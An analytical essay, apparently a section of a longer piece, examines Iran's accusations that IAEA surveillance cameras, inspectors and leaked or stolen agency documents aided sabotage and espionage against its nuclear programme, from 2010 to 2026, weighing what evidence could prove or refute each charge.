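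Some IAEA cameras send their data to Vienna. An older IAEA page, *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, gives the number as about 420 out of 1,250. But Grossi said the Karaj cameras had no means of transmitting data once installed. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the AEOI's spokesman, gave a similar account in IRNA's *AEOI spokesman* (2021). He said that the cameras save photographs on memory cards, which the two sides then seal, and that the IAEA "cannot have any access to the information".

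### What the sealed recordings rule out

If Kamalvandi was right, nobody in Vienna could have leaked camera footage from after February 2021, because the agency did not have it. The agency's behaviour supports this. In August 2021 it warned Iran that equipment that does not regularly transmit data could not be left unserviced for more than three months. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) explains that the memory cards and batteries need replacing at least that often. The agency then spent the autumn demanding the missing storage device, which it would have had little reason to do if it already had a copy of the footage.

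The agency did have access to footage from before February 2021. In theory, somebody could have leaked pictures from it showing where the machines stood, which might have helped a drone operator choose which part of the roof to aim at. There is no evidence that this happened, and Iran did not suggest it in its letter. The attackers would not have needed the pictures to find the building. According to Israel National News, The New York Times reported that the factory was on a list of targets that Israel gave the Trump administration in early 2020.

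A hacker would also have had trouble stealing the pictures. Malicious software might have got into a camera on a new memory card, but the hacker would still have needed a way to get the pictures out, and the used cards stayed in Iran.

Somebody could still have altered a camera before the agency installed it, for example by adding a hidden transmitter. Seals would not have prevented this, because the transmitter would already have been inside the case when inspectors sealed it. The agency's defence is its purchasing process. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014), an abstract for an IAEA symposium, explains that the agency had independent third parties assess the supplier when it bought the new system. But the abstract also lists member governments' support programmes as developers alongside the commercial vendors, and Iran might reasonably want to know which governments had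 worked on the design.

Iran could have looked for a transmitter without opening the cameras, because it controlled the building and a device that sends pictures by radio emits a signal that can be detected nearby. A transmitter that sent only rare, short bursts would be much harder to detect. Iran's letter does not mention any suspicious signals. An altered camera remains possible only in the sense that nobody has publicly ruled it out.

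### The settlement of December 2021

*Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reports that by December the Biden administration had threatened to call a special meeting of the Board if inspectors did not get access before the end of the year. Grossi and Eslami reached an agreement on 15 December, and Grossi sent the Board a short report on its terms the same day. The agency would give Iran a sample camera and technical information about it on 19 December, for Iranian security and judicial officials to analyse with inspectors present. It would install new cameras at Karaj before the end of the month. The two sides also promised to keep working on their other disputes.

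Iran described the deal differently. Kamalvandi said on state television that Iran had set three conditions. Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* lists them: Iran would complete its judicial and security investigation of the sabotage, the IAEA would condemn the attack, and Iran would inspect the new cameras before they went up. Kamalvandi denied that there was a new agreement and said that Iran had given its permission "after the three prerequisites were met".

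It is hard to confirm that Iran's checks on the damaged cameras, the IAEA's condemnation of the attack and the inspection of the new cameras were all completed. ISNA's *Iran voluntarily allows IAEA to replace its damaged cameras with new ones* (2021) reported on 15 December that Iran had finished its checks on "the affected cameras" and that the IAEA had taken steps to condemn the attack, but Grossi's report of that day contains no condemnation. The inspection of the new cameras began on 19 December, the day Kamalvandi spoke.

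Iranian officials examined the sample with IAEA experts on hand to answer their technical questions. Masterson cites a journalist's report that the agency had finished installing four new cameras by 3 January. Neither Iran nor the IAEA appears to have published results from the examination or from the checks on the old cameras. If the Iranian officials had found a transmitter, Iran would have had good reason to announce it.

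### What examining a sample can prove

Taking a camera apart could show Iranian officials whether the standard model contains a radio and whether its parts match the technical documents. If somebody had built a hidden transmitter into every camera at the factory, a careful examination of one might find it. That plan would also be risky for a spy agency, because experts in the many other countries that use the same cameras might find the transmitter too.

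Testing a sample is much less likely to reveal tampering if only one camera was altered, and a saboteur would need only one. Suppose the agency brings five cameras to Iran and somebody has tampered with one. If Iran picks one at random to test, it has a one in five chance of choosing the altered camera. If the agency picks, and Iran suspects the agency, Iran would learn almost nothing about the other four from the test. Grossi's report does not make clear who chose the sample, or whether it came from the same batch as the cameras sent to Karaj.

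Iran could not simply open all the cameras to check for tampering. The standard camera is designed to destroy its keys when opened, and the agency could no longer trust pictures from a camera that Iranian officials had taken apart, because they might have altered it or learned how to fake its pictures. That risk is also a good reason for inspectors to stay in the room during the examination.

Spare cameras would reduce the problem. If the agency brought eight cameras for a workshop that needed four, Iran could choose four at random to dismantle, and both sides could seal the rest until installation. Iran would then have a 50% chance of dismantling an altered camera if there were one among the eight, and about a 79% chance of dismantling at least one if there were two. Iran would still have to recognise the alteration, which could be difficult if somebody had replaced a chip with one that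 looked the same.

The larger weakness is that Iran could use the sample to learn about the cameras it was about to receive, but its accusation concerned the four that were in the workshop during the June attack. Three of those survived in some form, and by November they were under IAEA and AEOI seals along with the remains of the fourth. Grossi had already offered to let Iran examine the cameras with inspectors present. A joint examination with published findings would have been the best available test of the charge. ISNA's report suggests that Iran did carry out some checks on them, but it does not include the findings or mention whether inspectors watched.

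### The missing recording

The IAEA had its own suspicions about what had happened to the destroyed camera's recording. When a journalist asked Grossi on 17 December whether the footage could simply have vanished, he said, "It's very strange that it disappears." Business Recorder noted that the agreement two days earlier had not dealt with this question.

An unnamed AEOI official replied that the sabotage had destroyed the storage device and that the IAEA should explain why it did not prevent such attacks, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021). The safeguards agreement does not make the IAEA responsible for preventing attacks, and the IAEA has no means of doing so.

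Iran had kept other pieces of the camera, but Grossi reported in November that they did not include even a fragment of the storage medium or the recording system. An explosion can destroy a memory card, and workers may have swept up any fragments with the rubble. Iranian investigators may also have kept the parts as evidence, or Iran may have wanted to hide what the camera had recorded. The agency last exchanged storage media in Iran around late May. If it did so at Karaj, the missing device held about a month of pictures, possibly including the attack itself. The recording unit would also have been one of the first parts to check for signs of tampering, so its loss hurt any serious investigation of Iran's own charge.

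The agency worried more about the months after the attack, when it had no cameras in the workshop. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had resumed work there in August and had since made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges, Masterson reports. The newspaper found no evidence that Iran was diverting the parts to a secret site. But the IAEA could not check this or restore "continuity of knowledge", its term for an unbroken record of where equipment has been. When journalists asked Grossi whether the new centrifuges at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, came from Karaj, he said this "would be a logical conclusion".

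### The move to Isfahan

The new cameras at Karaj were in use for less than two months. On 19 January 2022 Iran told the agency that it would make rotor tubes and bellows at a new workshop in Isfahan instead, and that the agency could adjust its monitoring, Israel Hayom reported. On 22 January inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj and took down the cameras, according to the IAEA. Two days later they set up cameras in Isfahan, before production there had started. The agency gave no reason for the move. Iran may have wanted a safer building, since an attack had damaged the roof at Karaj.

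Iran then moved the Karaj machines to Natanz, and on 9 April it asked the agency to install cameras there too. The IAEA (2022) reported that inspectors finished the work three days later. Iran was still keeping the recordings, and it may have wanted them to trade for sanctions relief. It also took down many of the agency's cameras that June. But in the four months after its security officials examined the sample, Iran accepted IAEA cameras in three workshops and itself requested the ones at Natanz. This would be strange behaviour for a government whose investigators had concluded that such cameras guided the attack on Karaj.

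## The charge that inspectors were spies

Iranian officials could take a sample camera apart to check it, but they had no comparable way to test their suspicions about the inspectors. On 4 December 2010, five days after the bomb attacks on Majid Shahriari and Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, Iran's intelligence minister, Heidar Moslehi, said that the people the IAEA sent to Iran included "spies from intelligence services". According to AP, he did not name any of them or describe what they had done, so the agency had nothing specific to answer. Iran could have had any inspector it identified as a spy removed without giving a reason.

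Many governments would find such a charge plausible, because in the 1990s the United States used a UN weapons inspection mission in Iraq, separate from the IAEA, to collect intelligence on Saddam Hussein's government.

### The visit to Fordow on 18 August 2012

On 17 September 2012 Abbasi-Davani, by then head of the AEOI, made a more specific accusation in a speech to the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of all its member states. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Meeting* (2012), he said that somebody had used explosives on 17 August to cut the power lines between the city of Qom and the enrichment plant at Fordow, and that early the next morning an IAEA inspector asked to inspect the plant unannounced.

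He asked whether the visit and the explosion were connected. A power cut can damage centrifuges, so a saboteur would want to know whether this one had. He asked who other than an inspector could have got into the plant so quickly to "record and report failures". He also said that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says saboteurs cut power to nuclear site*, he added that attackers had hit the power lines to Natanz in the same way, but he gave no date. He did not name the inspector, and his only evidence was the timing.

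Ynet reported that the IAEA had no immediate response. Amano, then the director general, met Abbasi-Davani the same day and told him the agency was committed to "continued dialogue", according to a statement quoted in The Forward's *U.N. Warns Iran To Cooperate on Nukes*. The agency does not seem to have publicly explained why its inspector went to Fordow that morning.

The nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs had already published a good explanation of how an inspector could arrive so quickly. In *IAEA Inspectors' Risk in Iran* (2012), he wrote that the agency had inspectors in Iran every day of the year and that they often visited Fordow and Natanz. Iran's confidential arrangements with the agency also allowed "short-notice" inspections at those two sites on two hours' notice. To keep the advantage of surprise, inspectors had to be fairly close to the plant before they told Iran they were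 coming. Hibbs published this on 20 August, four weeks before Abbasi-Davani's speech. Iran had apparently not mentioned the explosion before that speech, so Hibbs can't have been trying to explain away the accusation.

The timing also fits a routine visit. The IAEA sent its Board a quarterly report on 30 August 2012, and inspectors had spent the month collecting information for it. They visited the Tehran research reactor on 6 August, the main Natanz plant on 11 August and a fuel plant at Isfahan on 22 August. The report gives the number of cascades at Fordow as of 18 August and at Natanz as of 21 August. The next report, in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2012), is dated 16 November, and its figures for Natanz and Fordow end between 6 and 11 November. A visit to Fordow in the second half of August was therefore likely, though not necessarily on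 the 18th.

How surprising the coincidence was depends on how often inspectors made such visits. If they made one surprise visit a week to each site, on a random day, the chance of a visit on the morning after a given explosion would be one in seven. But Abbasi-Davani described two explosions, and he could have made the same argument about either. The chance of a visit the day after at least one of them would be about 27%, or about 7% if inspectors visited each site once a month. Iran knows the real dates and could calculate the real figure. By 2019 such coincidences would have been hard to avoid, because the European Leadership Network counted 432 IAEA inspections in Iran that year, with inspectors at some key sites almost daily.

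It is also unclear why the saboteurs would have needed a spy. Abbasi-Davani told reporters that a back-up system had prevented any damage at Fordow, according to Israel National News. The IAEA's August report states that Iran was feeding uranium into four cascades there as of 18 August, the day after the explosion. This indicates that the attack had not stopped the plant, though it does not prove that every centrifuge was working. Member governments could read the report within two weeks of the explosion, and the Board made it public on 13 September. Abbasi-Davani told the conference that the plotters had learned from the IAEA's published reports that their attacks had failed. If so, they had no reason to risk exposing an agent by sending him to the gate the next morning.

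His complaint about the reports is stronger than his suspicion of the inspector. When the agency reports the results of an inspection made the day after an attack, the attackers learn something about the damage, even if the inspector is completely honest. Abbasi-Davani said that Iran had raised this danger with Amano in May 2012, when it showed him a device with explosives inside and asked him not to pass on such detailed figures. He complained that Amano's latest report was even more precise.

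The inspectors' knowledge of Fordow sometimes helped Iran. In January 2013 the website WND reported a massive explosion at the plant, which Iran denied. The IAEA's spokeswoman told UPI (2013) that Iran's denial was "consistent with our observations".

### What record would settle the Fordow question

The most useful evidence would be the agency's record of when it chose the date. The inspection was a surprise to the plant, but somebody at the IAEA had to plan it and assign an inspector. If a plan written before 17 August gives the next morning as the date, the visit was not a response to the explosion. (The saboteurs could still have learned of the plan and timed the explosion to come just before the visit, but that would be a leak of the schedule, not proof that the inspector was working for them.)

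If the agency chose the date only after the explosion, investigators would need to find out who chose it and what that person knew. The reason could still be innocent. A power cut can interrupt surveillance equipment, and if the agency had learned of one, it would have wanted to check that nobody had moved uranium during the interruption.

Iran's own gate logs would show how often inspectors made surprise visits to Fordow and whether they usually came early in the morning. Iranian staff at the plant could also report what the inspector did inside. Detailed questions about back-up power and broken machines would be more suspicious than ordinary work such as counting cascades and checking seals. Iran could have published this evidence without the agency's help, but Abbasi-Davani presented none of it in his speech.

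### The explosives alarm at Natanz in 2019

Iran's next major accusation concerned a female IAEA inspector. On 28 October 2019, a detector at the entrance to Natanz signalled nitrates, which some explosives contain, as she was going in. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said staff repeated the test several times and it was positive only for her. While waiting for a female employee to search her, she went to the bathroom, and when she came back the alarm no longer sounded. Iranian officials took samples from the bathroom and seized her handbag, according to AP's *IAEA disputes Iran claim that inspector tested positive for explosives* (2019).

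Iran also sent other member states a memo about the incident. Middle East Eye's *Iran says atomic inspector 'sneaked out to WC' to hide explosive traces* reports that, according to the memo, officials detected "alarming signals" on a toilet bowl and in parts of its piping, which they took apart. Iran confiscated the inspector's travel documents and did not let her leave the country until 30 October. It asked the agency to remove her from the list of inspectors for Iran.

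The IAEA said it disagreed with Iran's description of events but did not give its own. On the detention, it said that stopping an inspector from leaving, "particularly when instructed to do so by the IAEA", was unacceptable, according to Crisis Group. Gharibabadi replied that Iran had security concerns and did not intend to violate inspectors' immunity. In December the agency said it had found "no indication that would confirm" the allegation, according to SpaceWar. Rafael Grossi, who had just become director general, said that he stood by his inspectors and that the two sides had not reached a common understanding of what happened.

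If Iran's account is accurate, the detector was probably not malfunctioning, since it kept reacting to the same inspector. But swab tests can detect tiny traces, and nitrates are common in fertiliser. She could have picked some up on her hands or bag and then washed it off. Washing would also have removed traces of a real explosive, so the later negative test is weak evidence either way. The signals from the toilet are also weak evidence, because other people may have used it and urine naturally contains nitrate.

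A laboratory could have identified the substance and distinguished fertiliser from a military explosive. Ideally, Iran and the IAEA would have split each sample, because Iranian officials had collected the samples and the agency had no reason to rely on their results alone. Gharibabadi said he hoped further tests by both sides would explain what happened, but neither appears to have published results. In the public accounts of the incident, Iran does not claim to have found a bomb or any visible quantity of explosive.

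### Chips in shoes and papers from Fordow

The accusations broadened after the June 2025 war. On 12 July Mahmoud Nabavian, the deputy chairman of parliament's national security committee, asked why searches turned up microchips in inspectors' shoes "every time" they entered Iran's nuclear facilities. He called it a fact that the inspectors were spies. Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025), which took his remarks from Iran's Fars News Agency, mentions no photograph, date or name. Later that month Kayhan, a newspaper overseen by Iran's Supreme Leader, also wrote of spying devices in inspectors' belongings, according to Iran International, but added no new evidence.

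Nabavian insisted he had proof of spying. In remarks carried by the Saudi newspaper Okaz, he mentioned ten million documents that Iran had brought from Israel. But he also said that outsiders usually discovered sites such as Natanz through American satellites or intelligence services, which could find them without a chip in an inspector's shoe.

If Iranian guards had found chips on every visit, Iran would have many of them and could show one to journalists or ask a foreign laboratory to examine it. The chips might also have been harmless radio tags, which some manufacturers put in shoes to track stock. A hidden recorder could pick up conversations, but it would add little to what inspectors already know about a plant's layout from the design information. There is no public sign that the IAEA responded to Nabavian's claim.

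A month later, Iran formally complained about two inspectors, and this time the agency admitted that they had made a mistake. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), they had inspected Fordow on 14 May 2025 and taken some pages of the plant's design information to Vienna, when they should have left them in the agency's workspace at the plant. The IAEA returned the pages on 26 May and told Iran the next day that it regretted the "oversight". On 14 August Iran wrote that the two had breached the safeguards agreement and that it objected to their continued work in the country.

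The agency called this decision unjustified. It said the pages described part of the plant's interior but contained nothing that compromised its security, and that nobody had breached confidentiality. Iran had good reason to be alarmed, though, because the United States bombed Fordow less than four weeks after the pages were returned. Still, a spy could have avoided notice by copying the pages and leaving the originals in place. The incident shows that inspectors can be careless with sensitive papers, but there is no public evidence that anyone outside the agency saw these.

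### Searches of inspectors

By then Iran had been searching inspectors more aggressively for years. It introduced new security procedures in April 2021, the month an explosion cut the power at Natanz. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that several inspectors had since experienced "excessively invasive physical searches" at nuclear facilities. It does not describe the searches or give an exact number.

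The agency first complained in June 2021, and Iran agreed to review the procedures. On 30 August the agency wrote that the searches were continuing and that inspectors felt intimidated. It warned that Grossi would have to tell the Board if Iran did not act at once, and it wrote again in October. Iran answered on 8 November that inspectors should comply with the security measures and that the agency should send it specific evidence of any misconduct. It also said there was no legal basis for taking the matter to the Board. Grossi reported the matter to the Board on 17 November.

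Guards at a nuclear plant have to check visitors for weapons and hidden equipment, and Iran had suffered enough sabotage to justify careful checks. The agency objected to how far the searches went, arguing that parts of the new procedures violated the inspectors' immunity, kept them from working effectively and, in some cases, departed from normal security practice at nuclear sites. If Iranian employees had to undergo the same searches, Iran was probably worried about sabotage in general, but if guards searched only the inspectors this way, the agency would have a stronger case that Iran was singling them out. In either case, the searches could not stop a spy from remembering what he had seen.

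### The inspectors Iran removed in 2023

On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent to several inspectors, having recently removed another. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that Iran had excluded about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He said they had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. He did not give their number or nationalities.

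When Iran announced that it was removing these specialist inspectors, its foreign ministry said it was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). In Press TV's *US, E3 misused IAEA to achieve own political objectives* (2023), a ministry spokesman complained that the four governments had used the agency for their own ends. Iran did not accuse the inspectors themselves of spying when it announced the decision.

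The agency can send other inspectors, but replacing this experience takes time. Somebody who has visited a cascade hall many times is more likely to notice that the pipework has changed or that an operator's explanation doesn't fit the measurements. The timing made the loss worse. Bloomberg's *UN Started Stricter Checks After Iran Hiked Nuclear Enrichment* (2023) reported that the agency had begun stricter, unannounced checks at Fordow earlier that year because Iran had raised its enrichment level. In November, Grossi was still calling the removals a "very serious blow" to the agency's work, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

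Grossi accepted that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" what Iran had done. The agreement sets no limit on how many inspectors Iran may refuse. But he argued that this right was never meant to be used in a way that directly and severely damaged inspections, as Iran had done. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* quotes him telling the Board that this was "contrary to the cooperation that is required" for safeguards to work. The Board took no action against Iran at its November meeting.

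There is a good reason not to make a government explain why it rejects an inspector. If Iran had discovered that an inspector was working for a foreign intelligence service, it might be unable to prove this without revealing how it found out. But the same rule lets a government remove inspectors for being too good at their jobs, and outsiders usually cannot tell which reason applies. In 2023 the reason Iran gave was political, which makes the removals hard to defend as a precaution against spies.

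## Leaked and stolen IAEA documents

Removing an inspector does not let Iran take back information the IAEA already has on file. Some of the agency's confidential documents have reached outsiders over the years, and in the best-documented case Iran obtained them.

### Iran's copies of IAEA reports

Between 2004 and 2006, while the IAEA was investigating signs that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, senior Iranian officials circulated the agency's confidential reports among themselves. The evidence comes from the archive that Israel stole from Tehran in 2018. The Wall Street Journal's *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) reported in May 2022 that some of the IAEA papers in the archive had handwritten notes in Persian, and that Iranian officials credited "intelligence methods" for obtaining them. The article also found that the officials had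 used the reports to discuss how to respond to the agency. Their ideas included falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

David Albright, a former weapons inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told the newspaper that with the reports Iran could admit to what the agency already knew, volunteer what inspectors would probably discover anyway, and "better hide what the IAEA does not yet know". For example, if inspectors had evidence of experiments at one laboratory but did not know about a second, an official who had read their report could admit to the experiments at the first, describe them as civilian research, and empty the second. Without the report, he would have to guess how much to admit.

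The newspaper relied on papers that Israel had seized and on Middle East intelligence officials, who may have wanted to show that Iran had cheated. But the IAEA later reached a similar conclusion, writing in paragraph 60 of its 31 May 2025 report to the Board that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential agency documents. It added that this "may undermine the effective application of safeguards in Iran". The finding is a single sentence that does not give a date, the number of documents or how Iran got them.

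It is unclear whether these were the same documents. Grossi told reporters on 9 June 2025 that the matter "dates to a few years ago", according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. That phrase does not fit 2004 well, though he may have meant when the agency found out. When a journalist asked whether the papers were originally Iranian ones that Israel had seized and given to the agency, Grossi said no and added that the agency receives documents from member states and writes its own assessments. If Iran obtained papers that other governments had supplied, it could have learned what foreign intelligence services knew about its programme, and perhaps how they knew it.

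Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask during upcoming inspections. The agency's report does not include this detail.

Iran replied on 3 June in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran called the wording of paragraph 60 "slanderous", complained that the agency had offered no "substantiated proof or document", and demanded that it withdraw the accusation. Iran did not explicitly deny that its officials had ever had such documents.

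The IAEA can recognise its own documents by comparing a suspect copy with the original in its files, although Iran is right that nobody outside the agency can check a one-sentence finding. The agency also knows which documents it gave to Iran. In 2019, for example, it sent photographs and other supporting documents with its questions about Marivan, a site that Iran had not declared. Iran was entitled to study those, so the accusation presumably concerns documents that Iran was never meant to see.

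Nobody has publicly explained how the reports reached Iran between 2004 and 2006. "Intelligence methods" could mean a hacked computer, a recruited IAEA employee or a diplomat friendly to Iran with access to the files. Albright called Iran's access to the reports a serious breach of the agency's internal security, which suggests he suspected the secretariat rather than a member state.

The case lends some support to Iran's wider complaint. If Iranian intelligence could obtain confidential IAEA reports, Israeli or American intelligence probably could too. But Iran can hardly make this argument without admitting that it obtained the reports.

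### The hackers who called themselves Parastoo

On 25 November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo, Persian for "swallow", published data from an IAEA server. DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reported that the data included contact details for more than 100 scientists. The IAEA confirmed the theft and said the data came from an old server it had shut down some time before.

The hackers wanted the scientists to sign a petition for an IAEA investigation of Dimona, the site where Israel is believed to make fuel for its nuclear weapons, and threatened to publish their whereabouts and personal details if they didn't. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hacking the IAEA* reports that the hackers also mentioned a "motorbike & magnetbomb" cocktail. Ahmadi Roshan had died that way ten months earlier.

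In Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012), the nuclear policy analyst Jeffrey Lewis looked up scientists on the list and concluded that they worked with the agency's Atomic and Molecular Data Unit. The unit maintains databases on how atoms and molecules collide, for use in fusion research. As far as he could tell, none of the scientists worked on safeguards or nuclear weapons.

Amano, then director general, said on 29 November that the theft had taken place several months earlier. He admitted that the agency did not know everything about it but was "confident that safeguards information has not been stolen", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information*. Within hours the hackers claimed to have published confidential documents, satellite images and official letters, this time from one of the agency's new servers. Reuters could not immediately verify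 the material. The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information* quotes Mark Hibbs, who looked at the satellite images and said it was not obvious that they contained sensitive IAEA data.

Amano's statement is consistent with the safeguards department having its own network, but he made it while the agency, which the hackers had embarrassed, was still investigating. The group's identity is unknown. Its Persian name and grievance about Israel point towards Iran, but anybody could have adopted them, and Reuters noted that Iranian officials tended to deny involvement in cyberattacks.

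### Board reports in the press

The IAEA's reports on Iran are confidential when the agency sends them to member governments, but journalists often see them the same day. The agency circulated one on 13 November 2026, and by 13:17 Vienna time the Lebanese news site Naharnet had published the Associated Press's account of it, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. AFP covered the agency's report of 4 June 2026 just as quickly in *UN nuclear watchdog raises proliferation fears over Iran sites* (2026).

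These reports rarely stay secret for long. The Board released the report of 31 May 2025 after twelve days and the 3 September report (IAEA 2025) after eight. A leak to the press therefore gives the public the information a week or two early, but Israel and the United States already have it.

After a confidential IAEA report on new centrifuges at Natanz leaked in December 2020, Gharibabadi said that Iran would soon take legal action and that its objections and legal proceedings over confidentiality went back more than two decades. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, he also said that letters between Iran and the agency were confidential. Iran does not seem to have brought a case over that leak.

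Iran has better reason to complain about the letters than about the reports. In the autumn of 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran wrote to the IAEA that the offer worried it, and stressed that information on its programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". The concern was reasonable, since the money might tempt an IAEA employee as easily as an Iranian engineer. The agency described the letter in its November report, so Iran's request for confidentiality was in the news the day the report went out.

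On 15 November Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the early leaks a structural and intentional flaw in the agency's management and blamed American and European pressure, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). It is easy to accept that the flaw is structural, because so many people can open the reports on GovAtom. His claim of intent is much harder to judge without knowing who leaks them. Diplomats are the obvious suspects, but staff in Vienna have the text earlier.

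The IAEA could try to trace leaks by giving each user a copy of a document with tiny differences in spacing or wording. If a marked copy appeared in public, the agency could identify the user who had downloaded it. This would not catch a diplomat who read the main figures to a journalist over the phone.

### The files Iran said it took from Israel

In June 2025 Iran said it had stolen documents proving a much more serious charge. On 7 June the Iranian news agency Tasnim reported that Iranian agents had obtained an archive of confidential Israeli nuclear documents. The next day the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, described plans and data on Israel's nuclear facilities and promised to publish them soon, according to Iran International.

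On 10 June Iran's Fars News Agency quoted an unnamed Iranian intelligence source who said the files showed the IAEA passing Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence through secret channels. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* relayed Fars's claim that the IAEA had also given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Fars also said the documents proved that Grossi had cooperated fully with Israel and "followed its orders", according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*.

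The Iranian outlet IranView24 published the first batch the night before the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June. The files mainly concerned Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli envoy to the IAEA. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes the first document as an Israeli request to meet Grossi when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports. He did not yet run the IAEA, so the letter is not evidence of how he later handled Iran's confidential information.

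Another set of emails concerned a panel discussion at the University of Washington in November 2020. Zafary-Odiz was uncomfortable about sitting beside an academic who would talk about Israel's nuclear programme while she had to ignore it. IranView24 claimed that one of her correspondents, "Ali", represented the IAEA. Israel Hayom found nothing to support this and described him as a representative of the university.

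The Jerusalem Post also found public records of Grossi's visits to Israel and messages between him and Zafary-Odiz arranging consultations. It considered these routine and saw no sign that Grossi had neglected his duty to weigh evidence neutrally. Ynet wrote that nothing published so far seemed to deal directly with Grossi, perhaps because it had seen fewer of the files.

All three outlets are Israeli and had little reason to make the files sound damaging. But their descriptions are specific, and they agree on the main point, that most of the material was the envoy's correspondence. A message arranging a meeting is also poor evidence either way. Israel's envoy would meet the director general even if no one was passing on secrets, and an official who was could do so at the meeting without leaving any trace in the emails that arranged it.

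On 9 June, before Fars made its accusations against the agency, Grossi said that the IAEA had seen press reports but had received no official communication. He added that the information "seems to refer to Soreq", an Israeli research centre that the agency inspects. Ynet reported his remarks under the headline *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*, which overstates them, because Grossi was guessing at what Iran had taken and did not confirm the theft.

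Shafaq News' *Iran publishes “Classified Files” on Israeli nuclear program* describes more material that Khatib presented later. He said it covered weapons projects, facility locations, and the names of Israeli researchers and managers. The information might interest Iranian military planners, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the IAEA betrayed Iran.

### What document would prove the charge

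An Iranian letter in an Israeli file would be a good start toward proving that the IAEA leaked it, but it would show only that Israel had the letter. Israel might have hacked the AEOI, intercepted the letter on its way to Vienna, or obtained it from a third government. Israel might also have received the letter openly. The agency sent Iran's note of 3 June 2025 to all member states at Iran's request, so a copy of that note in Israel would not be evidence of a leak.

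Iran would therefore need to show that the letter was confidential and that Israel got it from the agency. If the Israeli copy carried a registration number that the agency had added on receipt, that would rule out a theft from Iran before the letter was sent and make a source in Vienna much more likely, but a hacker could still have taken the letter. To prove deliberate transfer, Iran would need evidence such as an email from an IAEA employee sending the letter to an Israeli official, with the technical data experts would need to trace the email.

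Comparable evidence in the scientists' case would be a message from an IAEA employee, sent before the attack, that named a victim and contained details not already public. The claim that Grossi took orders is harder to prove because governments constantly ask the director general to do things, and a request from Israel would be unremarkable even if he agreed to it. A convincing file would have to include an instruction and show that Grossi followed it against the evidence or his staff's advice.

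None of the files the Israeli outlets describe comes close to this. Iran had a strong reason to publish its strongest document on the day the Board voted against it. It might have held something back to protect a source, but it had already told Israel that the files were gone, and Khatib had promised to reveal how Iran got them. Iran could also have shown the material to the Board in private.

Iran had privately given the IAEA material about a different accusation only two weeks earlier. At a meeting in Tehran on 28 May 2025, Iranian officials handed over Persian-language documents, Western media reports and printouts of two emails. They said the material exposed a secret network that might have planted the uranium particles inspectors had found at two undeclared sites. The agency considered this unsubstantiated and did not change its assessment. So Iran knew how to submit documents and that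 the agency would want stronger evidence than this.

### The accusations against Grossi in 2026

By early June 2026, Iran was objecting to Grossi's public statements about the location of its nuclear material and facilities. Its mission in Vienna protested that the statements disclosed sensitive information, violated the safeguards agreement and the agency's Statute, and might make the agency responsible under international law. IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information* quotes the remark at issue, in which Grossi said that the uranium enriched to 60% was "still there, under the rubble or, in some cases, without rubble", and that some equipment might have survived the attacks.

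IMNA, an Iranian news agency, also wrote that he had discussed the coordinates of Iranian facilities, but the remark it quotes contains none and could not be used to aim an airstrike. A government deciding whether to attack again might still find it useful to know that uranium had survived and that some of it was not buried. Donald Trump was saying at the time that he knew exactly where the uranium was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

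Iran has a reasonable legal argument here, because the exceptions in Article 5 do not cover interviews by the director general. Grossi could reply that he drew partly on satellite images, which the agency was using to watch the key sites because its inspectors could not visit them. That would not fully answer the complaint, because he knew from the agency's inspections where the uranium had been before the war.

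In September 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the agency faced a credibility crisis because it had not responded to American and Israeli strikes on nuclear sites under safeguards, Press TV reported. In November Mohammad Eslami, the head of the AEOI, again accused the agency of leaking information, telling the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had "in effect, become one of our enemies" and was relaying information to them, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The IAEA did not immediately respond.

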